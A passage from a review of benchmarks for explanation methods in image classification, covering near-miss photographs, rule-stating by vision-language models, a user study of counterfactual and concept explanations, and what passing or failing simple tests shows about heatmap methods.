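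The dataset also includes near misses, which serve the same purpose as the almost-true figures in Kandinsky Patterns. Steinmann and colleagues found them by changing one condition of a rule at a time and looking for photographs that fit the altered rule. For "Double Serving", a near miss contains only one of the three categories, or all three.

Most models failed on these images. A ResNet-50 trained on 25,000 of the photographs reached 86.8 percent accuracy with positives and negatives weighted equally, but only 40.5 percent on near misses, which is worse than guessing. It had apparently learned to answer "yes" when roughly the right objects were present. The only model that did well on near misses, at 94.3 percent, was a small neural network that received COCO's object labels instead of the photographs.

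Neither model can be used to test heatmaps against these rules. The rules are not ground truth for the ResNet-50's heatmaps because it doesn't follow them, and the model that does follow them has no heatmap to score because it never receives an image.

The results are more encouraging for stated rules. Steinmann and colleagues gave vision-language models 24 labelled photographs per rule and asked them to state the rule, then apply it to new photographs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 75.5 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.8 percent and GPT-5.5 68.1 percent. Claude stated one rule exactly (a traffic light together with a bicycle, bus or train) but described another, "Double Serving", only loosely. A wrong answer can come from a wrong rule or a misread photograph. In a separate test, a program that searches for rules scored 72.3 percent when a vision-language model identified the objects and 89.2 percent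 when the program was given the correct object labels, so misread photographs probably explain many of the errors.

Researchers lose much of their control when they use photographs. They can't add a truck to a street and leave everything else unchanged, so they have to use whatever near misses exist. For "Surf Trip", the test set has 1,175 photographs of people without a surfboard but only three with more surfboards than people. The rest of the scene can also reveal the answer. Steinmann and colleagues point out that a model could predict "Surf Trip" from the presence of water, a shortcut that their near misses don't rule out. Because labels may be wrong or objects hard to see, they chose the images for the 24-photograph test by hand. The rules cover the presence and number of objects but not their position, and Steinmann and colleagues leave relations between objects to future versions.

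### What people learn from explanations

An explanation that scores well on a benchmark may still not help people understand the model. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested this with generated pictures of two imaginary animals built from blocks. One pair of legs sits further in along the spine in a "Peeky" and further out in a "Stretchy", so the class depends on the relative position of two body parts. They also made blue more common among Peekies and red among Stretchies when the legs were in an ambiguous position, so that using colour could improve the network's accuracy.

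They recruited 240 people online, none of them familiar with the pictures, and analysed the answers of 192. Each participant saw one kind of explanation and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. The baseline was the simplest kind, a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's output. The second kind highlighted regions that matched concepts found automatically inside the network. The third showed counterfactuals, versions of a picture that the network had generated to move its answer gradually from one animal to the other. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, where guessing would give 50%.

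| Attribute | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Shape of the blocks | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Participants did clearly better with the sorted pictures than with the concept explanations, which left them doing worse than chance. The explanations often highlighted the whole animal, so participants couldn't tell whether the concept was its colour, shape or legs. Heatmaps had the same weakness with the grey cubes in CLEVR-Hans.

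Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted pictures overall. They helped people notice the legs and the colour, but made them worse at judging the background. The generated pictures changed the background very slightly, and some participants took this as a sign that the background mattered.

The study is stronger evidence than the human evaluation of CoReX, where experts ranked explanations by usefulness, because here the researchers could check the answers. They had changed one attribute at a time and measured the effect on the network. But they tested one network and one way of presenting each explanation, and specialists with more practice might have understood the concepts better.

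### What a failure or a success proves

Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that does badly on their animals would probably also do badly on natural images with overlapping features. They don't claim that a method that does well on the animals would do well on natural images. This is reasonable, because a method that is supposed to show what any image classifier relied on should work on easy pictures too. Failing on an easy picture therefore counts against the method, but succeeding on one doesn't show that it works on harder pictures.

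Failing a simple test can be much stronger evidence about a method than passing it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a method is equally likely to work in general or only in simple cases. Suppose also that a method that works in general passes the test 95 percent of the time, and one that works only in simple cases passes 80 percent of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the method works in general from 50 to 54 percent, while a failure lowers it to 20 percent.

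*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) tests ten heatmap methods on images containing a letter and two boxes of different sizes on a black background. In the simple tasks, only one object determines the label. In the complex tasks, objects interact: the label may be 1 only if both boxes are present, for example, or one box may determine whether the network should use the letter or the other box. Most of the methods did reasonably well on average in the simple tasks, but this success did not carry over to the complex ones, where no method reached an average IoU of 0.5 in any task. The failures did carry over to natural backgrounds, where results were similar but generally worse.

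A failure is weaker evidence when the test may be faulty. In the invented example, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the test is faulty, in which case it fails methods at random half the time. A failure then lowers the probability only to 39 percent.

As in the blame problem, the test network may not follow the rule. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by testing their networks on new images with every relevant combination of letter and boxes before they scored any heatmaps. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suspect this kind of fault in one benchmark they reviewed, where networks with built-in explanations did no better than explanation methods applied afterwards. They attribute this result to the benchmark requiring a very accurate network.

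The ground truth can also be doubtful. Sixt and colleagues counted the shape of the blocks as relevant and posture as irrelevant, but changing the shape reversed the network's answer in 3.9 percent of cases and bending the animal reversed it in 3.6 percent. The difference is that only shape pushed the answer in a consistent direction. A participant who called posture relevant had a reasonable case, even though the answer was wrong by this standard.

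Sometimes a method scores poorly because the measure is flawed. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) included random noise among the heatmaps it ranked, and two deletion-type measures ranked the noise highly on a ResNet-50. If a real method scores worse than noise on such a measure, the problem is probably with the measure rather than the method.

Even when a benchmark correctly shows that a method fails, the cause may be specific to that benchmark's images. Domeniconi and colleagues deliberately included very small shapes to challenge coarse heatmaps, so a low score there may reflect resolution alone. Resolution may also explain Grad-CAM's failure on CLEVR-XAI, where the target of a simple question covers only about 3 percent of the picture on average. In Nishankar and colleagues' photographs, the object covers 18 percent, and Grad-CAM tied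 for the best outline score on ResNet-50. Its failure on CLEVR-XAI shows that it does not locate the evidence in every picture, but does not rule out that it can find a large object in a photograph.
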